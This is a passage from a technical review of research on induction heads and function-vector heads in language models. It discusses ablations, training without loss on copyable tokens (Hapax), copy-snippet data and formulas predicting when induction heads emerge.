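|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads. Accuracy on word pairs fell sharply only when Crosbie and Shutova removed 3 per cent of heads, which lowered it to 69.4 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent when they removed random heads. The effects were generally smaller in InternLM2-20B, where removing 1 per cent of heads lowered accuracy on repetition from 88.1 to 73.4 per cent.

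They also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1 per cent of heads cut that improvement by 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 per cent.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with a larger role in few-shot prediction. Some studies measured the token-loss difference, some used only small models, and none controlled for the correlation between induction heads and FV heads. Only the last reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison. The two studies partly agree, because Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads when they didn't exclude heads that scored highly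 as FV heads. But nobody computed FV scores for the heads Crosbie and Shutova ablated, so the correlation is a plausible but not established explanation for their result.

The results in the blocked-attention column don't necessarily count against this explanation, because the blocking would disable both mechanisms. In those runs, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, so the heads evidently depend on that attention pattern. But it also stopped the last colon from attending to the labels after earlier colons, where FV heads get much of their information.

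The tasks may also matter. "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a model could answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, and copying helps less in many of those. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with exclusion would show whether the difference comes from the heads or the tasks.

### What induction heads copy at different depths

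As Olsson and colleagues proposed, a head can do something like induction without matching identical tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found such heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is a tool for examining what a head attends to across many texts and which features of the tokens cause that attention. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example pairing a word with its translation or opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

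One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. Luger and colleagues traced the match to a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line. The head then raised the probability of the token it had attended to, a line break. Its query-key part therefore matched loosely, but its output-value part copied literally, as an ordinary induction head's does. The researchers traced this one head's behaviour in detail but didn't ablate it to see whether predictions depend on it.

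Prefix matching on random tokens would miss this head, since random tokens don't form rhyming verse. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score would miss it for the same reason, so their ablations may have left many looser induction heads in place. Their finding that induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models therefore applies only to literal induction heads.

A head that copies a token from the prompt can't produce "down", even if it matches loosely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified what they call concept induction heads, which seem to copy a word's meaning instead. They looked for heads that make a model predict a later part of a word that is about to repeat. If a tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", a literal induction head about to copy the word attends to "window", while a concept induction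 head attends to "ane", where the model has read the whole word.

In Llama 2 7B, mean-ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Ablating the literal induction heads left it able to translate but unable to copy random tokens. Neither ablation impaired its copying of English words, presumably because either kind of head is enough for that. Without its 32 strongest literal heads, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression instead of copying it. The results for literal heads in Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

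These experiments suggest that some induction-like heads do matter for abstractive tasks, but not the ones that the usual score finds.

### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both scores through training, using eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. These times are approximate because there were so few checkpoints.

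Many of the heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head. The heads that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

We would expect this if induction were a step towards the FV mechanism, the first of two explanations they discuss. A head that can already find the answers in a list of examples may need only a change in what it writes to the residual stream to become an FV head. But some FV heads never had a high induction score, so induction can't be the only route.

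The other explanation is that FV heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because they split their attention between induction and other functions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing only the FV heads that lack significant induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. I put limited weight on that argument, since the experiment excludes from removal only the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score, and many FV heads fall just below that cutoff.

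That leaves room for induction to have remained part of what they do.

The absence of function-vector (FV) heads turning into induction heads is weaker evidence than it seems. There were hardly any FV heads at step 1,000, so few if any could have become induction heads in the period when most induction heads formed.

As with bigram prediction and induction heads, the order in which the mechanisms appear doesn't show that the later one needed the earlier one. Training may produce induction heads first because copying is easy to learn and reduces the loss quickly. It may then reuse some of them for few-shot tasks because they already attend to useful positions. Without induction, the same heads or others might have learned the FV mechanism directly.

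Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, well before the FV heads were strong. Induction heads may have produced those first gains, but the model was also learning many other things at that stage. Ablating induction heads at early checkpoints would show whether few-shot accuracy depended on them then.

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the FV mechanism, and they suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, where they trained models without the loss on tokens that induction could predict.

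## Training without loss on copyable tokens

If function-vector (FV) heads can only develop out of induction heads, a model that hardly learns to copy should also do badly on abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues trained such a model in a paper first titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025). They kept the architecture and training text the same and changed only which tokens count towards the loss.

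Before that, they had tried to suppress induction heads directly. In one attempt, they penalised attention to the positions that induction heads would attend to. When they measured this attention on separate sequences of random tokens, the model learned to avoid it there but still copied in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the prefix-matching scores fell, but the model attended to a neighbouring position and copied from there. It could probably do this because previous-token heads also write each token's identity into the next position.

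They also gave fresh random weights to any head whose score passed 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Evidently models learn some way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss.

### Which tokens count

Şahin and colleagues call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the sequence. The set of masked positions is

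$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \text{there is an } i < j \text{ with } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}.$$

In the sequence a b c a b, only the last b is in this set, because the pair "a b" has occurred before. The second a stays in the loss. It repeats an earlier token, but it follows c, and nothing has followed c before, so induction could not have predicted it. The loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of remaining positions:

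$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model still reads the last b and can use it to predict later tokens.

This removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. Suppose a occurs a third time. If b follows again, the position is left out of the loss. If d follows, the position is included, and any probability the model gave to b raises the loss. Copying an earlier successor is therefore never right at the positions included in Hapax's loss, so the reliability of repetition there is zero. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on this reliability and on how often pairs of tokens repeat.

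The mask also affects pairs that a model could predict without looking back. "Of the" might occur dozens of times in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, but only the first occurrence counts toward the loss. So besides having less incentive to copy, a Hapax model trains less on common pairs than a normal model does, and rarer continuations make up more of its loss.

### The models

Şahin and colleagues mainly compare two models with 1 billion parameters, one normal and one Hapax, which started from the same random weights. They trained both with Pythia's settings on the Pile, a large collection of texts. Each model trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps. The Hapax model's loss excluded 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7 per cent.

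Exact matching misses near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space before it. These are different tokens, but their embeddings in the normal model have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A model could therefore still learn something about copying from such pairs. A stricter variant, Thresholded-Hapax, counts two tokens as the same if their similarity is above 0.3, which masks 52.5 per cent of the text. Many of the masked tokens have little to do with copying, because at this threshold each token matches roughly its four nearest neighbours.

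Şahin and colleagues also trained a control in which they masked random tokens. Without this control, poor copying could just be due to training on fewer tokens. The control ran for only 5,000 steps.

### Weaker copying and fewer induction heads

To test copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether they predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the normal model's, and Thresholded-Hapax's was 89 per cent lower. At step 5,000, the Hapax model was right 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the control with random masking. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens were masked, rather than from masking itself.

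The Hapax model also became less likely to repeat passages from Wikipedia as training went on. On extractive few-shot tasks, it nearly always did worse than the normal model when the difference was significant. For example, it correctly gave the first of three listed words 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.9 per cent for the normal model.

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent at some point. Their scores rose sharply early in training and many later fell, much as Yin and Steinhardt saw in the Pythia heads that became FV heads. In the Hapax model, only one head ever passed 80 per cent, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. The ten highest-scoring heads averaged 61 per cent in the normal model, 40 in Hapax and 36 in Thresholded-Hapax.

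To find out what the heads did with the token they attended to, Şahin and colleagues mean-ablated the top ten one at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the correct token. They ablated each head only at the last position, to avoid disturbing what earlier heads had written at other positions. Two of the ten heads lowered the correct token's probability in the normal model, and six did in Hapax.

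The mask should produce this result. To avoid repeating an earlier successor, a head must first find that token and then lower its probability. Hapax training therefore favors keeping the matching half of induction while reversing the copying half, which affects what the experiment can show about FV heads.

### Abstractive tasks

They tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Twenty-six tasks came from Todd and colleagues, and the other eight involved translating single words into English. The sentence-level tasks are classifying news articles by topic, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions.

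| Accuracy (per cent) | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer not in examples | Hapax, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
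| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard evaluation, the two models did about equally well overall. Hapax was better on 13 of the 22 tasks where they differed significantly. It was much worse on all three sentence-level tasks and, on average, slightly worse on tasks involving letters and capitalisation.

Some of the normal model's correct answers on abstractive tasks come from copying. These tasks can have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the prompt as the answer to another example. One task, naming a musician's instrument, has only four possible answers. If they were equally common, the right one would appear among five examples with probability $1 - (3/4)^5 \approx 0.76$. A model could score fairly well by repeating an answer it has just seen.

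The right half of the table excludes such cases by using only examples with other answers. On the instrument task, the normal model's accuracy fell from 23.9 per cent to zero, while Hapax's rose from 1.4 per cent to 3.5 per cent. On these examples, Hapax did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly.

However, I think this second evaluation favours Hapax. The sentiment task has only two answers, positive and negative, so if none of the examples may share the right answer, all five must show the wrong one. That misleads a model that repeats what it has seen and helps one that avoids repetition, as Hapax seems to. In the standard evaluation, Hapax got 17.4 per cent on sentiment, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the right answer in the examples, Hapax got 36.8 per cent and the normal model got 2.7 per cent.

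The standard evaluation has the opposite bias, so the fairest comparison is on tasks whose answers hardly ever repeat, where the choice of evaluation makes almost no difference. These are translation and four tasks on word forms and meanings. Hapax was significantly better than the normal model at all four word tasks. It gave the right past tense 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent for the normal model, and the right plural 76.6 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent. Its advantage in translation means less because both models were so poor at it.

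The normal model stayed significantly ahead on only two tasks, the multiple-choice questions (by about one point) and capitalising whole words (78.2 to 59.0 per cent). The capitalisation result was the same in both evaluations, so repeated answers can't explain it. A 2.8-billion-parameter Hapax model did better at capitalisation than its normal counterpart, so the deficit may not be a lasting effect of suppressing copying.

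Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from one to five improved the accuracy of the normal model and both Hapax variants on most tasks, so the models were not relying only on what they had learned in training.

Thresholded-Hapax did much worse overall, scoring 10.9 per cent in the standard evaluation and 12.8 per cent when the examples did not contain the right answer. It had lost over half of its training signal, so this is weak evidence that abstractive tasks need copying. It was still about as good as the normal model at naming a country's capital (29.1 per cent, compared with 29.6), and it was better at translation, with 7.9 per cent. Şahin and colleagues suggest that translation did not suffer because words in different languages rarely have similar enough embeddings for the mask to treat them as the same. A control with 52.5 per cent of tokens masked at random would help show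 how much of the overall decline was due to reduced training.

### The token-loss difference without copyable tokens

By the usual measure, token-loss difference, the Hapax model didn't learn from context. The normal model's difference rose suddenly early in training, but Hapax's became negative and kept falling, meaning its predictions were worse late in a text than early on.

This could happen even if context were equally useful to both models for everything except copying. Suppose copyable tokens make up 10 per cent of the tokens at position 50 and 40 per cent at position 500, and a normal model has a loss of 2 nats on copyable tokens and 3.5 on the rest. The token-loss difference is then

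$$(0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 3.5) - (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3.5) = 3.35 - 2.90 = 0.45.$$

A model that avoids repetition might have a loss of 4.5 on copyable tokens and the same 3.5 on the rest. Its token-loss difference would be $3.60 - 3.90 = -0.30$. For both models in this example, the difference comes only from the larger share of copyable tokens later in the text, because neither model gets better at predicting a given kind of token as the text goes on.

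Şahin and colleagues therefore recomputed the measure using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable. Both models now improved gradually, with no significant difference between them. The abrupt rise in the normal model's token-loss difference thus seems to occur mainly because the model is learning to copy. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion that the measure is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy, with evidence from training that ablations could not provide.

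Hapax had lower loss than the normal model on non-copyable tokens at both positions. Its loss on all tokens was higher, as expected, because the text contains repetition that Hapax was trained not to reproduce.

### How robust the result is

The significance tests compare two trained models on the same questions. They account for the limited number of questions but not for variation between random seeds, and the main comparison uses only one seed for each kind of training.

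Şahin and colleagues trained both kinds of model with two more seeds for 18,000 steps, using different hardware and a different number format. The results had the same pattern as the main run, though these were not exact replications. In the two normal models, 8 and 9 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 1 and 2 in the two Hapax models. The normal models' token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600 before settling at about 0.42. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800, then became negative.

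When the right answer was not among the examples, both the normal and Hapax models stayed below 3 per cent on abstractive tasks until step 3,000, and then improved together. By then, the normal models had already been through the abrupt change. This is some evidence that the change is not a necessary step, since we would otherwise expect Hapax models to learn the tasks later or not at all.

With 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, Hapax scored 25.2 per cent in the standard evaluation and the normal model scored 23.0. When the examples did not include the right answer, Hapax scored 30.3 per cent and the normal model 18.4. This larger gap is partly due to the bias in that evaluation. On sentiment, for instance, the larger Hapax model scored 28.8 per cent in the standard evaluation and 86.7 without the right answer. Hapax was still worse than the normal model on the sentence-level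 tasks in the standard evaluation, at 23.2 per cent compared with 41.2.

All of these models are fairly weak at the tasks, and their training ended early. Training of the 1-billion-parameter models stopped at step 19,900, while the FV heads in Pythia kept getting stronger until step 143,000. The Hapax runs therefore provide little evidence on whether strong induction heads help later in training.

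The Hapax model developed both FV heads and the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had described. Ablating the FV heads reduced its accuracy on abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did, so the model apparently learned the usual mechanism for these tasks. Since few of its heads ever had high prefix-matching scores, most of its FV heads probably did not start out as strong induction heads.

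### A slight tendency to match before training

The Hapax model still had some heads that matched prefixes, including one that scored close to 100 per cent. Near-copies may have contributed, since the mask removes only exact copies from the loss. The model may also have benefited from finding earlier successors so that it could avoid predicting them. Şahin and colleagues tested another explanation, that later heads match prefixes to some extent whenever previous-token heads supply the right information. Hapax training doesn't directly discourage previous-token heads, which have other uses, such as combining the fragments of a word.

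They took the normal model at step 0, when its weights were still random, and replaced the output of layer 4 with that layer's output at step 5,000. By that step, layer 4 had previous-token heads, but neither it nor any earlier layer had induction heads. If untrained heads in later layers began to match prefixes, the new input had to be the cause, because the heads' own weights had not changed.

The highest prefix-matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03 on these sequences, and the strong induction heads in the trained model scored above 0.8, so the tendency is slight. But the three heads with the highest scores after the replacement were also among the top five at the end of normal training. Two of the Hapax model's three strongest prefix-matching heads had responded to the replacement too. Both models started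 from the same weights, so a head's random starting weights seem to affect whether it later becomes a prefix-matching head.

This evidence comes from a single initialisation, and Şahin and colleagues replaced the whole output of layer 4, which contains more than previous-token information. Replacing only the output of that layer's previous-token heads would be a more direct test.

This tendency may explain why Hapax weakened induction heads but didn't eliminate them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a smaller model, a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs, and gave no weight in the loss to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Hardly any induction heads formed across four seeds. The previous-token heads were weaker too, so the model may also have lacked the information that later heads need for matching. Wang and Murfet did not test abstractive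 tasks.

### Which dependence the experiment rules out

The results are strong evidence against the claim that a model must become good at literal copying before it can learn abstractive tasks. The Hapax models did not change abruptly and had few strong induction heads, yet they learned word forms at least as well as the normal models and began to learn abstractive tasks at about the same time. The first version of the paper concluded that copying is not essential for learning abstractive mechanisms. The published version concludes more cautiously that the developmental link between the two is weaker than researchers had thought.

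A weaker claim could still be true: FV heads may need some form of matching to develop. Every Hapax model still had at least one head with a high prefix-matching score, and training with the mask still rewarded other heads for attending to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A model might learn to find the answers in a list of examples this way, even if it rarely copied them. Testing this would require training a model whose later heads can't match on the previous token at all, and then evaluating it on the same abstractive tasks.

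Hapax shows that FV heads can form without most induction heads. In normal training, however, FV heads may still usually develop from induction heads, because the model learns to copy anyway.

These results don't contradict the large drops in performance that Crosbie and Shutova found when they removed induction heads from trained models, because a model can rely on heads at run time that it didn't need in order to learn the ability. In Şahin and colleagues' ablations, removing the two strongest previous-token heads from the normal model brought its accuracy close to zero, but the same kind of removal did less damage in Hapax and less still in Thresholded-Hapax. The normal model had come to rely on a few heads for an ability that a model with the same architecture and initial weights learned to support in a more distributed way.

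## Changing the training text to promote induction

Masking copyable tokens removes most of the reward for induction. The opposite approach adds repetition to the training text so that induction heads form sooner or become stronger. How much this could help depends on how soon they form without the added repetition, which Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider measured in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*.

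### When induction heads form in ordinary text

They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per weight update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point where induction heads begin to form. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 models and found that the number of updates before this point is roughly

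$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}.$$

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the formula gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 390.$$

At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is about 820 million tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that Pythia's induction heads appear at around step 1,000, but the formula estimates when the scores start to rise, while they are still low. The Pythia models were also used to fit the formula, so this isn't an independent prediction.

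Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them form after 35 per cent fewer updates but 30 per cent more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. However, all six Pythia models used the same batch and context size, so the evidence on models above 350 million parameters comes from a single training setup.

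The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens is inflated because both numbers include the factor $B \times C$, which varies about 4,000-fold between models. A better test is predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance. Individual predictions can be far off. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 1,800 updates, while the average over three seeds was about 2,900.

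The formula may also fail for long contexts. A longer context contains more repetition, but it also divides the induction head's attention among more positions. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads form later as contexts grow past some length, though they are unsure why.

### How often and how reliably pairs must repeat

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95 per cent of sequences contain no repeated pair of tokens. To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, but it didn't start to rise significantly earlier. Induction heads did not form when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair.

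They then separated two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "Anna Oslo Ben Lima Anna Oslo Ben Rome", three of the eight tokens are repeats (the second "Anna", "Oslo" and "Ben"), so the frequency is 0.375. "Anna" and "Oslo" are followed by the same token as before but "Ben" isn't, so the reliability is 2/3.

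To vary the two independently, they generated text from the pair statistics of web text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. The boundary between the models with and without induction heads is approximately

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. Reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9 per cent of tokens begin a repeated pair, and induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, the share is the same, but copying would be wrong nine times out of ten and induction heads don't form.

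This boundary doesn't apply directly to ordinary text. Induction heads formed in models trained on 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, even though the frequency in those passages is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07, far below the 0.30 that the formula requires. One likely reason is that the generated text applied the same reliability to every token, whereas in real text a name or technical term may reliably have the same successor while "the" has a new one almost every time. A model could learn induction from the reliable tokens even if the average is low. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, is above the boundary, with a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35 at the same length.

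In a further experiment with artificial languages, repetition alone was not enough to produce heads with high prefix-matching scores. When the underlying language made each token independent of the one before, no head scored high, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models still learned to copy, and had heads that raised the logit of the right token without attending to the expected position.

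### Adding copied spans at equal compute

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether a model learns more from context if some of its training goes to pure copying exercises. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets between the natural texts. A forward snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A reversed snippet repeats them in the opposite order, and a third variant chooses between the two at random each time. After $t$ of the $T$ natural tokens in the training budget, the probability of inserting a snippet before the next text is

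$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

so it falls from 50 per cent to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, with three seeds each, and compared them with models trained on natural text only. The number of updates was the same for every variant, so the snippets took the place of some natural text.

| | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 30 × 16 | 30 × 24 |
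| Benchmark average, natural text only | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Benchmark average, best snippet variant | 22.5 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Perplexity, natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, forward snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

The benchmark average covers 14 standard few-shot tests, and the differences are within the noise. These tests may not be sensitive enough to show much, because several, such as MMLU, are multiple-choice tests on which models this small do little better than guessing.

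The models also did 19 function-style tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, with ten examples per prompt. The variants performed about equally well at the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text clearly performed best.

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The snippets raised it at every model size, adding 0.17 nats of loss in the smallest models and 0.06 in the largest. Some of this increase may be due to the natural text that the snippets displaced. The amount displaced depends on how the snippets were packed. They would make up at least a fifth of all training sequences if each 41-token snippet took up a whole sequence, but only about 1 per cent of the tokens if they shared sequences with natural text. Sabry and Belz say they did not take advantage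 of the efficiency of packing, which suggests that the true share is closer to the first figure.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on synthetic data before natural language. Adding a synthetic phase to the usual training could help, but it helped less as the amount of natural text grew. At equal compute, natural language was always at least as good as synthetic data. Even with only 100 million unique tokens of natural text, training on them several times worked better than every kind of synthetic data tested.

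### What happened to the head scores

Sabry and Belz scored the heads on random spans of 500 tokens. Every training snippet had the same length, so a head could predict a forward copy by always attending 20 positions back, without matching any tokens. Such a head would score close to zero on a 500-token span.

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets worked as intended. They led to slightly more strong induction heads, which appeared three layers earlier in the 0.13-billion model and two layers earlier in the 0.5-billion model. In tests on the smallest model, natural text alone gave two heads with a score above 0.5. Forward snippets gave three when the mixing rate started at 25 or 50 per cent, but only one when it started at 100 per cent.

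At 1 billion parameters, the result reversed. The model trained on natural text had its first clear peak in an earlier layer than any Bi-Induct model, and 12 of its layers had a head with a positive score, compared with six in the model trained with forward snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models.

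They scored only the final checkpoint, so "earlier" here refers to layers, not training time. Forming induction heads sooner in training would probably have saved little time. With their batch size of 64 and context size of 1,024, the formula above predicts that induction heads start to form after about 1,700 updates, or 110 million tokens, which is 4 per cent of the smallest model's training and a smaller share for the larger ones.

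*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) has more direct evidence on timing. Adding synthetic data while induction heads were forming made them develop faster in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, data derived from the 14-million-parameter model worked even better than data derived from the larger model itself.

### A head's score and its necessity

A high induction score doesn't show that the model depends on the head, so Sabry and Belz zeroed the output of the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer by that score and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the function-style tasks relative to each intact model, with the figures for random heads in brackets.

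| Change in accuracy (per cent) | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| Forward snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Forward and reversed | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, the model trained on natural text lost the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that it relies on a few induction heads, while the Bi-Induct models spread the computation across more of them. They suggest that the early snippets train several heads to copy, and that these heads remain as backups after the snippets stop appearing.

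This would explain how a head can have a higher induction score but be less necessary. Suppose one model has a single induction head with a score of 0.6, and another has three with scores of 0.9, each able to copy a token on its own. Removing the highest-scoring head stops the first model from copying but has little effect on the second. The score measures only that head's attention, while the effect of removing it also depends on what the rest of the model can do without it.

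The pattern across sizes is reasonably good evidence that the models differ. If the training text made no difference, natural text would have the largest loss at all three sizes only 1 time in 64. But several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the difference to backup heads.

No layer had more than 24 heads, so the top 2 per cent was always a single head. The ablation therefore removed one head from every layer, including layers without induction heads. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only three of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score. If a layer had two strong induction heads, the ablation removed only the stronger one.

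The smallest models also hardly used the information in the examples. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the example answers, accuracy fell in the larger models but not in the 0.13-billion models. So the largest drop in the table, 22.6 per cent, is in a model that apparently hadn't learned the tasks from the examples at all. Removing random heads from the same model raised its accuracy by 17 per cent, so the figures at this size are very noisy.

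At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text may have lost more accuracy because it started with higher accuracy. If its accuracy fell from 30 to 24 per cent when the heads were removed, and a Bi-Induct model's fell from 27 to 24 per cent, the relative losses would be 20 and 11 per cent. The induction heads would then have contributed more in the first model, but the second would not necessarily have any backups for them.

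Finally, unlike Yin and Steinhardt's ablation, this one did not exclude function-vector heads, so removing some of them may have caused part of the accuracy loss. A better test would remove all heads above a fixed induction score except the strongest function-vector heads. If the Bi-Induct models then lost as much accuracy as the others, backup heads would be the likely explanation.

### Why reversed copies produced almost no reverse-copying heads

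In the reversed copy A B C, C B A, the model should predict B after the second C, since B is the token *before* the first C. Reverse copying can't use the same matching as induction, because the position of the first B holds no information about the C that comes after it. A transformer could instead learn a head that attends from the second C to the first C and copies the "B" that a previous-token head wrote there. This takes the same two kinds of component as induction, but the later head uses the previous token's identity through its values instead of its keys.

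Sabry and Belz measured how much each head attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The highest score was about 0.04, and training on reversed snippets didn't noticeably raise it. Duplicate-token heads like those in the indirect-object circuit would also score highly on this test, so these models apparently had hardly any of those either.

The experiment doesn't establish why, but the most likely reason is that ordinary text repeats phrases forwards, so only the snippets rewarded reverse copying, and by the end of training almost none were left. Reverse-copying heads may have formed early and then taken on other functions, which a score from the final checkpoint would not show. The models may also have learned the reversed snippets by position, since the copy mirrors the original around the space in the middle. Testing earlier checkpoints on reversed sequences of various lengths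 would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Reweighting the tokens that involve induction

Wang and Murfet changed how much each token of the existing text counts towards the loss, instead of adding text. They call this patterning, which means choosing the training data to produce a particular internal structure. They trained versions of their 3-million-parameter model in which the tokens most closely tied to induction had zero, two or four times their normal weight.

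To choose the tokens, they started from a trained model and sampled many slightly altered versions of one head's weights, favouring versions that kept the average loss $L$ low. For each token in the training text, with loss $\ell$, they then estimated the head's susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(L,\; \ell - L).$$

This shows whether the loss on that token changes more or less than the average loss as the head varies. The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 such numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the numbers vary most, reduces them to a few scores. The second score, $z$, is strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the later parts of a rare biological term on its second appearance.

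Each token's weight in the loss depends on $z$ and on a chosen maximum or minimum weight $a$:

$$w(z) = \begin{cases} a & z \le -2 \\ 1 + (a-1)\,\dfrac{-z}{2} & -2 < z < 0 \\ 1 & z \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

With $a = 4$, a token with $z = -1$ counts 2.5 times, and with $a = 0$ it counts half.

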